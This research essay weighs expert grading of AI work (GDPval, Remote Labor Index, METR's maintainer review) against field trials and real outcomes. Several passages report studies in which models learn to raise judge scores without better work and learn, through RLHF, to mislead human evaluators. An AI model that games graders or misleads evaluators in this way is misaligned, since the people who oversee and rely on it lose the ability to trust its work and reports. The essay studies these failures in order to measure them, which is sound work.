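# Field trials and deployment outcomes as checks on expert-graded AI work

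## What expert grading is used to check, and why it may not be enough

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict text. Its developers then set it tasks, score what it produces, and adjust it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This stage is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward. A program can compute the reward for a maths problem with a known answer or for software that comes with tests, but nobody can write such a program for a legal memo or a quarterly financial report.

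For work of that kind, developers use a judged reward, in which a model reads the output and scores it, usually against a written marking scheme. The model being trained can learn to raise its score without getting better at the job, so developers also want an outside check. They tend to trust expert grading most, in which professionals in the field score the finished work.

The professional scores the artifact, or deliverable, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a code change. The outcome is what happens once somebody uses it, including whether the person who asked for it accepts it, how long the whole job took, what errors turn up later, and how it affects patients or profits. Most doubts about expert grading arise because a grader doesn't have to use the artifact.

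### How a model learns from a judged reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, set out the usual procedure. Every training task comes with a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry a weight. Training then runs in a loop:

1. The model writes several answers to the same task.
2. A judge model goes through the rubric and marks each criterion as met ($g_k = 1$) or not met ($g_k = 0$).
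3. A formula turns the marks into one number between 0 and 1. Criteria with positive weights describe things the answer should contain, and criteria with negative weights describe faults it should avoid:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

4. The training algorithm compares each answer with the others for that task and shifts the model towards the ones that scored above the group's average.

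Commercial developers seem to be adopting rubric-based training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as production systems whose technical reports suggest the use of rubric-like criteria, though it adds that companies often document the practice only in part. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states fairly explicitly that, for hard-to-verify tasks, the company dropped the older kind of reward model, which learns from large numbers of human comparisons to output a single score. The model being trained now also judges answers, and the company trains both skills together with only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but because the same model writes and grades the answers, one would want somebody else to check that claim.

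### Why the score can rise while the work does not improve

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum of three terms:

$$\text{score} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the judge's combined biases (such as a preference for long or flattering answers), and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Training raises the total. If $B$ is easier to raise than $r_{\text{true}}$, training will raise $B$ instead, and nobody can tell from the score because nobody observes $r_{\text{true}}$ directly.

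Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three leading models from different developers then re-marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Under the weak judge, the training score climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off. Among criteria for which the trained model had just begun to earn credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose over training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge made mundane mistakes, such as crediting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, accepting a claim the answer never made, or crediting text on roughly the right topic.

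With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow, but another comparison in the study suggests that better judges don't solve the problem. The panel of three models compared answers from the strong-judge medical run with answers from the untrained model. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

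A plausible reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things that should be present and under 9% to faults. Listing every way an answer can mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should mention. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same split in clinical consultation, where training raised coverage by five points but cut appropriateness by twenty-eight, to less than half the untrained model's score.

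A panel of models did the checking in these comparisons, though, and it may miss the same errors as the judge it is checking. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that on individual criteria the panel agrees with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

### Overoptimization, and what "gold" has meant

The terms used here come largely from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study. A proxy is a measure that people optimize or report in place of the thing they want. The gold measure is the one they treat as true and use to check the proxy. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls.

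Gao and colleagues wanted to plot that stage, which takes many gold measurements, and human labels cost too much. Instead, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one. This gold score rose at first and later fell.

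The curves had a regular shape that depended on $d$, the distance the model had moved from its starting point. This distance is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For the simplest method, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the fit was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, and $\beta$ shrank as the proxy model grew, so the model could be optimized further against a larger proxy before the gold score began to fall.

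Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score were just the gold score plus well-behaved random error, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's error must be systematic. In their example, longer answers may well be better among ordinary answers, so the proxy comes to favour length itself. Training then pushes answers to lengths at which longer answers are no longer better.

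*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall also appears in methods that train directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. It defines overoptimization more strictly, as the regime in which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. The looser definition, which includes a plateau, is probably more useful in practice, because a developer who has to pay for gold measurements will have only a few and can seldom tell a plateau from the start of a decline.

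The gold measure in this literature has always been the better measure available, rather than the truth. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family and says that this judge is not ground truth. It argues that a fixed bias in the gold judge would shift the whole curve by a constant, and so couldn't make the gold score fall while the proxy rises. For example, a grader who is always half a point too generous doesn't distort a before-and-after comparison. This seems right, but it implies that bias is dangerous when it isn't fixed, as when a grader is too generous to long, confident, well-formatted reports and training gives reports more of those qualities.

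Expert grading is the next check after grading by a stronger model, and for the most capable models it may be the only one available. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the grades from a stronger model kept out of training began to diverge from them at about step 120, so the researchers used the version from step 100. They point out that a company training the world's strongest model would have no stronger model to consult and would need human experts.

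In Goel and colleagues' expert check, 25 machine-learning researchers spent a total of 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals, with three researchers per goal and 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. But they found those plans less feasible and slightly less clear to carry out, and these are the two criteria closest to actual use. On feasibility, the trained model won only 36.4% of comparisons. The experts still predicted, in 73.4% of comparisons, that the trained model's plan would lead to better research. Nobody carried out the plans, although Goel and colleagues call doing so the ideal test.

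Some evidence suggests that training can teach AI models to mislead human graders as well as automated ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences. After training, human evaluators misjudged answers to questions 58.5% of the time, up from 42.9%, and programs 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%, though the models had become no better at the tasks. A professional who spends an hour on each deliverable is presumably harder to mislead, but one has to measure how much harder.

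### A ladder of evidence

Expert grades sit near the bottom of a ladder of checks that runs from a judge's score to the effect on people and firms. Each step captures something the one below it misses, but takes longer and usually costs more. The delays in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Evidence | What it adds | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic or model score | Whether the output meets criteria that somebody wrote down in advance | One program run or model call; seconds to minutes |
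| Expert grade | Faults that nobody thought to list | Often an hour of a professional's time per comparison; days to weeks |
| Acceptance by the recipient | Fit with the needs, rules and context of the person who commissioned or must maintain the work | That person's attention; days to weeks |
| Time and cost in a field trial | Hours spent on instructing, checking and repairing, set against the hours the job takes without AI | Many people doing their own real work, with AI access assigned at random; months |
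| Errors found later | Faults that both grader and recipient missed | Following each artifact after hand-over; weeks to years |
| Final effect on people or firms | Whether the work, and its faults, made any difference | Large samples, because so much else moves the same figures; months to years |

Suppose a finance director asks for a quarterly report and an AI system writes it. A judge model checks it against a rubric that requires cash flow, a comparison with last year and a note on currency risk. The report includes all three and scores high. An accountant who grades the report reads it as a colleague would, finds the outlook section a bit generic but the margins believable, and prefers it to a version written by a person. The director sends it back once before accepting it, because the board now wants sales split by region, which the accountant didn't know.

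An analyst spends two hours checking and reformatting a report drafted by AI. This may or may not be faster than writing it from scratch, and the only way to find out is to compare it with similar reports that people prepared without AI. A month later, an auditor discovers that the report counts one subsidiary's revenue twice. The score, the grade, the acceptance and the timesheet were all favourable, but they were all recorded before anyone knew about the mistake. Whether the mistake matters depends on who relied on the figure. The damage could be many times what the draft saved if a bank lent against it, but there may be none if nobody used the report.

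In software, AI work that passes automated tests can still fail expert review. In an August 2025 *Research Update*, the research organization METR had an AI agent attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now well out of date, and passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its code changes and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and those needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair each, about a third of the time a human had taken to do the whole task. METR's staff are not the projects' maintainers, and they describe the repair times as very rough. Still, METR thinks the gap between passing tests and being fit to merge helps explain why its own randomized trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down.

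### What a grade would have to predict

Field trials and deployment outcomes are closer to what people care about than grades are, but they are weaker evidence about the artifact itself. A grade concerns only the artifact, while an outcome also depends on the person who requested and checked it, the tools they had, and the organization around them. If a firm switches to a model with better grades and its reports get finished no sooner, the graders may have been wrong, or every report may still wait a week for the same director's signature. Outcomes can also improve while the artifacts stay the same, because staff have learned what to check. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional deliverables, defends measuring capability directly on similar grounds, since adoption and growth figures lag by years and are harder to attribute to the model.

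Suppose a stage of training changes a model's average expert grade on a fixed set of tasks by $\Delta G$. Let $\Delta Y$ be the change in some outcome when comparable people do comparable work with the later version of the model instead of the earlier one. The question is whether $\Delta G$ predicts $\Delta Y$.

Statisticians would call the grade a surrogate, an early and inexpensive measure that can replace a later outcome only if effects on the grade predict effects on the outcome. Reports with better grades may tend to turn out better even when this condition fails. Among reports by human accountants they probably do, because careful people tend both to write clearly and to add correctly, but training can improve a model's writing without improving its arithmetic. A field trial that compares work with AI against work without it tests whether AI helps at all. However well run, it yields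 an estimate of $\Delta Y$ only when somebody repeats the comparison with a second version of the model.

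## Reading an expert-graded result

The best-known expert-graded test of AI work is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Its headline figure is the share of comparisons in which a professional rated an AI system's work at least as good as a human expert's. That share has risen a lot since the launch. To judge whether the work has improved as much, readers need to know what the graders saw, how often they are likely to be wrong, and how OpenAI derives claims about time saved from their verdicts.

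### From an occupation to a win rate

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations that account for the most wages, for a total of 44, from lawyers and nurses to film editors and private detectives. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks that reflect their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the deliverable that the professional produced. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a formatted guide to handling reservations.

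The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the published results come from these. Grading works as follows:

1. The model receives the request and the files and produces a deliverable in one go, with no chance to ask questions. It does every task three times.
2. A professional from the same occupation sees the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by the human expert.
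3. The grader ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking in writing, which takes over an hour per comparison on average. The AI deliverable wins, ties or loses against the human one.
4. Three graders do this for each of the model's three attempts, so each model gets nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in all.

At an hour apiece, that is close to one person's working year for every model tested.

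### Scores since the launch

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, led the first results with 47.6% wins or ties. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review by the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score by February 2026, at 74%. Patwardhan and colleagues give roughly the same figure on their 2026 conference poster.

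The gap between two models can depend on whether ties are counted. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, while another version of GPT-5.2 scored 71% with 50% wins. The two are three points apart when ties are included and ten points apart on wins alone. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because for some tasks the human version leaves little room for improvement.

The newest official result comes from GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal follow-up test, which has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on this test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The article doesn't give either model's score, and because the tasks are new, readers can't add the 6.2 points to the older 74%.

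Part of the rise on the original test may not come from better models. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks are written as if from a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is presumably easier for a model that can look up what happened. Developers have also had the 220 public requests to practise on, though it's unclear whether this has raised any scores. Neither effect looks big enough to explain the rise from 47.6% to 74%.

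GDPval-AA, a derived version run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is easy to confuse with the original, but no human grades it. Systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes how Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared models' deliverables with one another in the first version. These comparisons produce Elo ratings, as used in chess, which rank the models but can't show how any of them compares with a professional.

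Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the revised version, although Astra did better on several of the company's other tests of office work. Under the standard Elo formula, that gap means Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra's work may have been less thorough, or the judge may have favored the polish that extra turns add. Finding out which would require human graders.

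### What sways a grader

The graders weren't fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style of the deliverables. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who noticed could tell which deliverable came from a machine. This could bias the grades in either direction, since some professionals distrust AI work and others are probably curious to see it win.

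Presentation seems a bigger worry. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first at launch and stood out for its document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* notes that both models did much better on spreadsheets and other visual formats than on plain text, and suggests that graders reward neat layout even when the content is no better. That may be right, but Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, so the comparison mixes format with subject.

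Patwardhan and colleagues ran a more direct test, keeping the model and the tasks the same and changing only the instructions. They added a general prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its files to images, look at them, and fix anything cut off, overlapping or illegible. The share of runs in which the model inspected its work this way rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The win rate rose by five percentage points.

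Those five points reflect a real improvement, because black squares make a financial report worse. The prompt also asked for checks on correctness, so formatting may not account for all of the gain. But telling a model to look at the pages before sending them doesn't make it a better analyst, and that instruction raised the grade by nearly as much as the 6.2 points that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra on the newer test. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI also trained that model to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides and spreadsheets. A finance director who mainly cares whether the numbers are right can't tell how much of the 6.2-point gain comes from better numbers. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that graders may also weigh accuracy, looks and usability differently.

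The results also depend partly on how much detail the requests give. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a figure, how to approach the problem, or what format to use. GPT-5's performance fell, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Graders rated 89% of the full requests as about as clear and detailed as requests in real life. But a person who gets a clear request at work normally also knows the client, the firm's habits and what happened last quarter, while the model has only the request and the files.

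Brand and Burnham similarly object that GDPval supplies the necessary information and little else, whereas an office worker has to find it among all the other files on the company's drives. They compare it with APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work from the company Mercor. Mercor deliberately hides the relevant files among duplicates and unrelated projects. APEX-Agents tasks take a person about two hours, against seven for GDPval, yet the top score in February 2026 was 30%. The top score on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, was 4%. The extra files can't explain the whole gap between APEX-Agents and GDPval, because Mercor also revised its tasks to make them harder for models and has a model mark the answers against a rubric. Brand and Burnham still expect progress on all three tests to correlate with real usefulness, though more for delegating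 single tasks than for replacing whole jobs.

They also raise the question of whether anything encourages graders to think like a paying customer instead of judging by appearances. OpenAI's description of the grading doesn't settle this.

### What 71% agreement can establish

On average, two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the AI deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human one. They calculate the agreement between two verdicts $H_1$ and $H_2$ as the average of $1 - |H_1 - H_2|$, so a tie against a win counts as half agreement.

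Because of this half credit, two graders who each picked one of the three verdicts at random would agree about 56% of the time. The experts' agreement was therefore about 15 points above chance, and the automated grader's about 10. The automated grader is thus a poorer substitute for the experts than it appears from the five-point gap, and OpenAI recommends human graders over it. It was also less reliable on the output of strong OpenAI models, perhaps because it is itself an OpenAI model and models tend to favour their own answers.

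Experts agree more when the question is narrower. In Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, which covers finance and law, experts mark answers against specific criteria, and two experts agree 79.6% of the time. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. So we should expect agreement to fall as models improve and the comparisons start to matter.

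How good does a single grader have to be for two of them to agree 71% of the time? Suppose there are no ties, one deliverable really is better, and each grader picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71$$

This gives $p \approx 0.82$. A majority of three graders is then right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.92$$

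So 71% agreement is compatible with quite good grading, provided that several people look at each deliverable. Independent mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, so they don't inflate a high score. This happens because a grader who errs at random sometimes picks the worse deliverable. In this simplified setting, a model whose work was better in 87% of comparisons would appear to win 74%.

But $p \approx 0.18$ also solves this equation. Graders who picked the *worse* deliverable 82% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often. Nobody thinks professionals are wrong that often in general, but they could be for a particular kind of fault.

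In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons between a financial report by a person and one by an AI system, 20 of the AI reports look better but are worse because they count a subsidiary's revenue twice, in a place where nobody would find it in an hour. Each grader still correctly picks the report that is better on the visible evidence 82% of the time, so in those 20 comparisons each grader picks the wrong report 82% of the time.

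Agreement across the 100 comparisons is still 71%. But a majority of three is now right in about 75 cases instead of 92, and even a majority of a thousand could never be right in more than 80. Hiring more graders removes the mistakes they make separately but not the ones they share. To detect a shared mistake, somebody has to check the report in a way the graders didn't, for example by reconciling it with the accounts.

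### How bad the losses were

A deliverable can lose a comparison over a minor flaw, such as a dull layout, or a serious one, such as recommending fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked a second set of experts to review a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 3% of the losing deliverables as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis, and about another 26% as unfit for use. In 23% of cases, the second expert thought GPT-5's version was better than the human's. The remaining deliverables, roughly half, were usable but not as good as the human's.

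GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If the sample is typical, up to 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use, including up to 2% that were catastrophic. GPT-5 is over a year old, and newer models may well do better. Still, a win rate doesn't distinguish deliverables that are usable after light editing from ones that could lead to a lawsuit, and a developer could raise it by ten points without fixing any of the latter.

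The experts re-examined only the deliverables that lost, but an error the first grader missed would more likely be in one that won.

### From grades to hours

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), stated that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. OpenAI explains there that these figures cover only the time and price of running the model, and leave out the work of the people who have to check and use the result. In the research paper, OpenAI tries to include that work.

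Let $H$ be the time a professional needs for the job, $M$ the time the model needs, $R$ the time it takes to review the model's work, and $w$ the model's win rate. Someone who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole job again if it isn't good enough will spend on average

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

Patwardhan and colleagues put $H$ at 404 minutes and $R$ at 109. GPT-5 needed four or five minutes and won 39% of the time, so $T$ comes to about 360 minutes. The speed-up is 404/360, or 1.12. Their results for four OpenAI models look like this:

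| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Trying the model saves time only if $w$ exceeds $(M+R)/H$, which is about 28% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's $w$ is well below the threshold, so using it would have slowed the professional down.

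The last column should be taken with some caution. It uses the average win rate for every new attempt, as if a model that had just failed a task had the same chance on the next try. At the other extreme, if GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of tasks and never on the rest, every further attempt would cost another review and gain nothing. (In the other direction, the professional can improve the prompt after each failure and will get faster at reviewing, as Patwardhan and colleagues' own caveat to the formula has it.)

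For a rounder example, take a job of 7 hours, a review of 1.5 hours, a model that takes almost no time, and a win rate of 0.48. This is close to Claude Opus 4.1's launch score and counts ties as good enough, which the paper's definition of $w$ doesn't. The expected time is

$$1.5 + 0.52 \times 7 = 5.14 \text{ hours}$$

and the saving is 1.86 hours, or 27%. Now add a 10% chance that the work contains an error which the reviewer misses and which later costs 20 hours to put right. This adds two hours on average, for a total of 7.14, and the saving has disappeared. The break-even risk is 9.3%. People make unnoticed errors too, so what belongs in the calculation is the extra risk from using AI, and that could be negative. Expert grades can't supply this number, because an error that graders miss doesn't lower the grade. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost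 of catastrophic mistakes.

The most doubtful step, I would have thought, is one that gets less attention.

The formula uses the win rate as the chance that the professional can use the work, but a losing deliverable can still be usable. Roughly half of GPT-5's losing deliverables in the severity check were. If a professional redid only the 18% or so that were unfit for use, the same formula would give a speed-up of about 2.2 instead of 1.12. A deliverable can also beat a poor human version and still be unacceptable. GDPval doesn't test for this, but a golden baseline (the rate at which reviewers approve human work already known to have been accepted) would help to detect it.

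The times are also uncertain. $H$ is based on the times professionals reported for their own work, and elsewhere the paper gives an average of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, not 6.7. With the higher figure, GPT-5's speed-up would be about 1.24. $R$ is the time graders took with a finished human version beside the AI one. Someone who has only the AI version and must put their name on it might need much longer. Field trials avoid these guesses by recording how long people actually take.

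### When training aims at approval

Graders' blind spots become more dangerous once developers train models to get good grades. When OpenAI launched GDPval, it reported that further training of an experimental version of GPT-5 improved the model's performance on the benchmark. The improvement could reflect better work, work that appeals more to graders, or both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training a language model on a model of human preferences left evaluators wrong about its answers to questions more often than right. If evaluators err independently, adding more of them then makes the majority verdict less accurate. A majority of three would have been right about 61% of the time before training, slightly more often than one evaluator alone, but only about 37% of the time after training, less often than one alone. On programming, where evaluators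 remained right more often than wrong, a majority of three would still be more accurate than one evaluator, but its advantage would shrink from about eight percentage points to two.

Goel and colleagues (2025) and Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained models against AI judges rather than human approval, so their studies bear less directly on the question. In both studies, the checkers could see the trained model's weaknesses, but whether these showed up in the result depended on what the checkers were asked. This is a reason to have experts grade accuracy, feasibility and presentation separately, instead of relying on a single overall preference as GDPval's headline figure does.

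Neither study measured whether training made errors harder for professionals to find. A future study could test this by planting known errors in deliverables from before and after training, giving the same professionals an hour with each, and counting the errors they miss. If they missed more in the later deliverables, a rising win rate would partly reflect errors they failed to notice.

### The case for grading

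A developer choosing between two versions of a model still has good reasons to start with expert grades. One is that a panel of professionals can grade a new model within weeks, while there is still time to change it.

Expert grading also makes it easier to tell why two versions of a model got different results. Both versions get the same requests and files, and graders compare their work with the same human deliverables, so a difference in grades comes from the model or the way it was run. Graders can also be kept mostly unaware of who did the work, although its style may give them clues, whereas an employee in a field trial always knows whether she has AI.

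Expert grading also covers far more kinds of work than a field trial, which typically follows one occupation in a few firms. Running a trial for each of GDPval's 44 occupations every time a new model comes out isn't feasible. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduce *GDPx*, a rival benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis on which the best model scores just 12%. They doubt that GDPval's breadth is worth having and call it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. They may be right if the goal is to predict AI companies' revenue, but a hospital administrator or an estate agent learns more from GDPval.

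There is a little evidence on whether gains in GDPval scores correlate with anything outside the test. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 across 19 types of business department, such as engineering and marketing. Departments with larger GDPval gains on their tasks tended to shift more of their requests to OpenAI's large reasoning models (a correlation of 0.34).

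This is the right sort of comparison because it compares a change in grades with a change in behaviour. But a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between departments. With 19 departments, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so there may be no relationship. Usage is also an ambiguous outcome. A marketing department might send more requests to a new model because its drafts are better, or because each draft now takes three attempts.

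## Testing whether the recipient accepts the work

Acceptance is a natural check on expert grades, because a recipient such as a finance director knows things a grader doesn't. But the word covers three different situations. A grader may imagine what a client would say. The person who owns the work may say whether they would take it, without having to use it. Or a real client or maintainer may take the work and have to deal with the consequences. Published acceptance rates for AI work range from under 3% to over 80%, and much of that spread comes from who decides and which work reaches them.

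### Graders who imagine a client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps) on 240 past freelance projects, including ring designs, floor plans, animated adverts and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. For each project, a freelancer supplied the brief, the input files and the finished work. Three evaluators compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and vote on whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

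Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Asking whether a client would accept the work is meant to fix this. It probably helps, but no client takes part. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports that a panel of 40 judges made the decisions. They spent 11.4 minutes on each, while GDPval's graders took over an hour per comparison. A real client would know what they had wanted and could ask for changes. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, so it can't cover the common case where a client sends back a first draft and accepts the second.

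The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. This is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly all the AI work failed, and two evaluators who each approved a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree 95% of the time. It's more reassuring that the researchers audited every deliverable the evaluators had passed.

When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects (six of 240). Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% (38 projects). Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave 16.1% for the same result. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* says the figures differ because evaluators had graded only 218 projects when the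 US government restricted access to the model. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page also ranks Fable 5 first, at 15.8%. The page gives no margin of error, but 38 successes in 240 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 21%, so chance can't explain the rise.

The set-up also changed, though. The original runs had a budget of $30 per project. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and a desktop with over 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. A firm using AI could do the same, so the gain is real in that sense. But without a run of an older model in the new set-up, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from better models.

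The Center for AI Safety also tried to automate the evaluation. It built an AI judge and tuned it to approve about 3% of the work from four older models, as the human evaluators had. But on newer models, the judge approved two to three times as much work as humans did. It approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, compared with 6.25% for humans, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a malformed, untextured mass. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. The human evaluators are presumably harder to fool, but nobody seems to have checked their decisions against those of actual clients.

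In February 2026, the top score was about 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on GDPval. I think the 70-point gap reflects differences in the tasks more than a difference between what graders like and what clients accept, because both tests compare AI work with a professional's and count a tie as a success. The Remote Labor Index has a lot of 3D, video and audio work, which requires software that agents still operate badly. At launch, 35.7% of AI deliverables were incomplete or malformed and 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files. Any grader would reject an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. Scale AI describes an agent that had to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a ring, but ignored the picture and sent two new ones showing different rings.

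Project length seems to matter less than one might think, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index don't fall as projects get longer. To isolate the effect of the standard, someone would have to ask people reviewing GDPval's deliverables whether a reasonable client would accept them, as the index does.

### Maintainers who review code they don't have to merge

The people who own the work know its standards better than a hired evaluator does. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often the maintainers of open-source software projects would accept AI-written fixes that pass a benchmark's tests. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from open-source projects and scores an AI system's fix by running tests on it. In a real project, a developer submits the fix as a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's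 maintainers review and then either merge into the main code or turn down.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, covering 95 issues. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged at the time, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. For each one, the maintainers said whether they would accept it, their reasons if not, and how close it was to being fit to merge.

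The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, a figure called the golden baseline. They therefore turned down about a third of the work that their own projects had once accepted. Most of the rejected changes seem to have been close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated the human changes, on average, 90% of the way to being mergeable.

METR therefore expressed every approval rate as a percentage of the baseline. After this adjustment, the merge rate for AI changes was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed changes for each of Sphinx and pytest, so the strictness of those projects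 can't be distinguished from the strictness of their reviewers.

The maintainers' reasons for rejection fell into three main groups:

- **Code quality:** the change was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the change fixed the issue but broke other code.
- **Core functionality:** the change didn't resolve the issue or contained a bug, although it had passed the tests.

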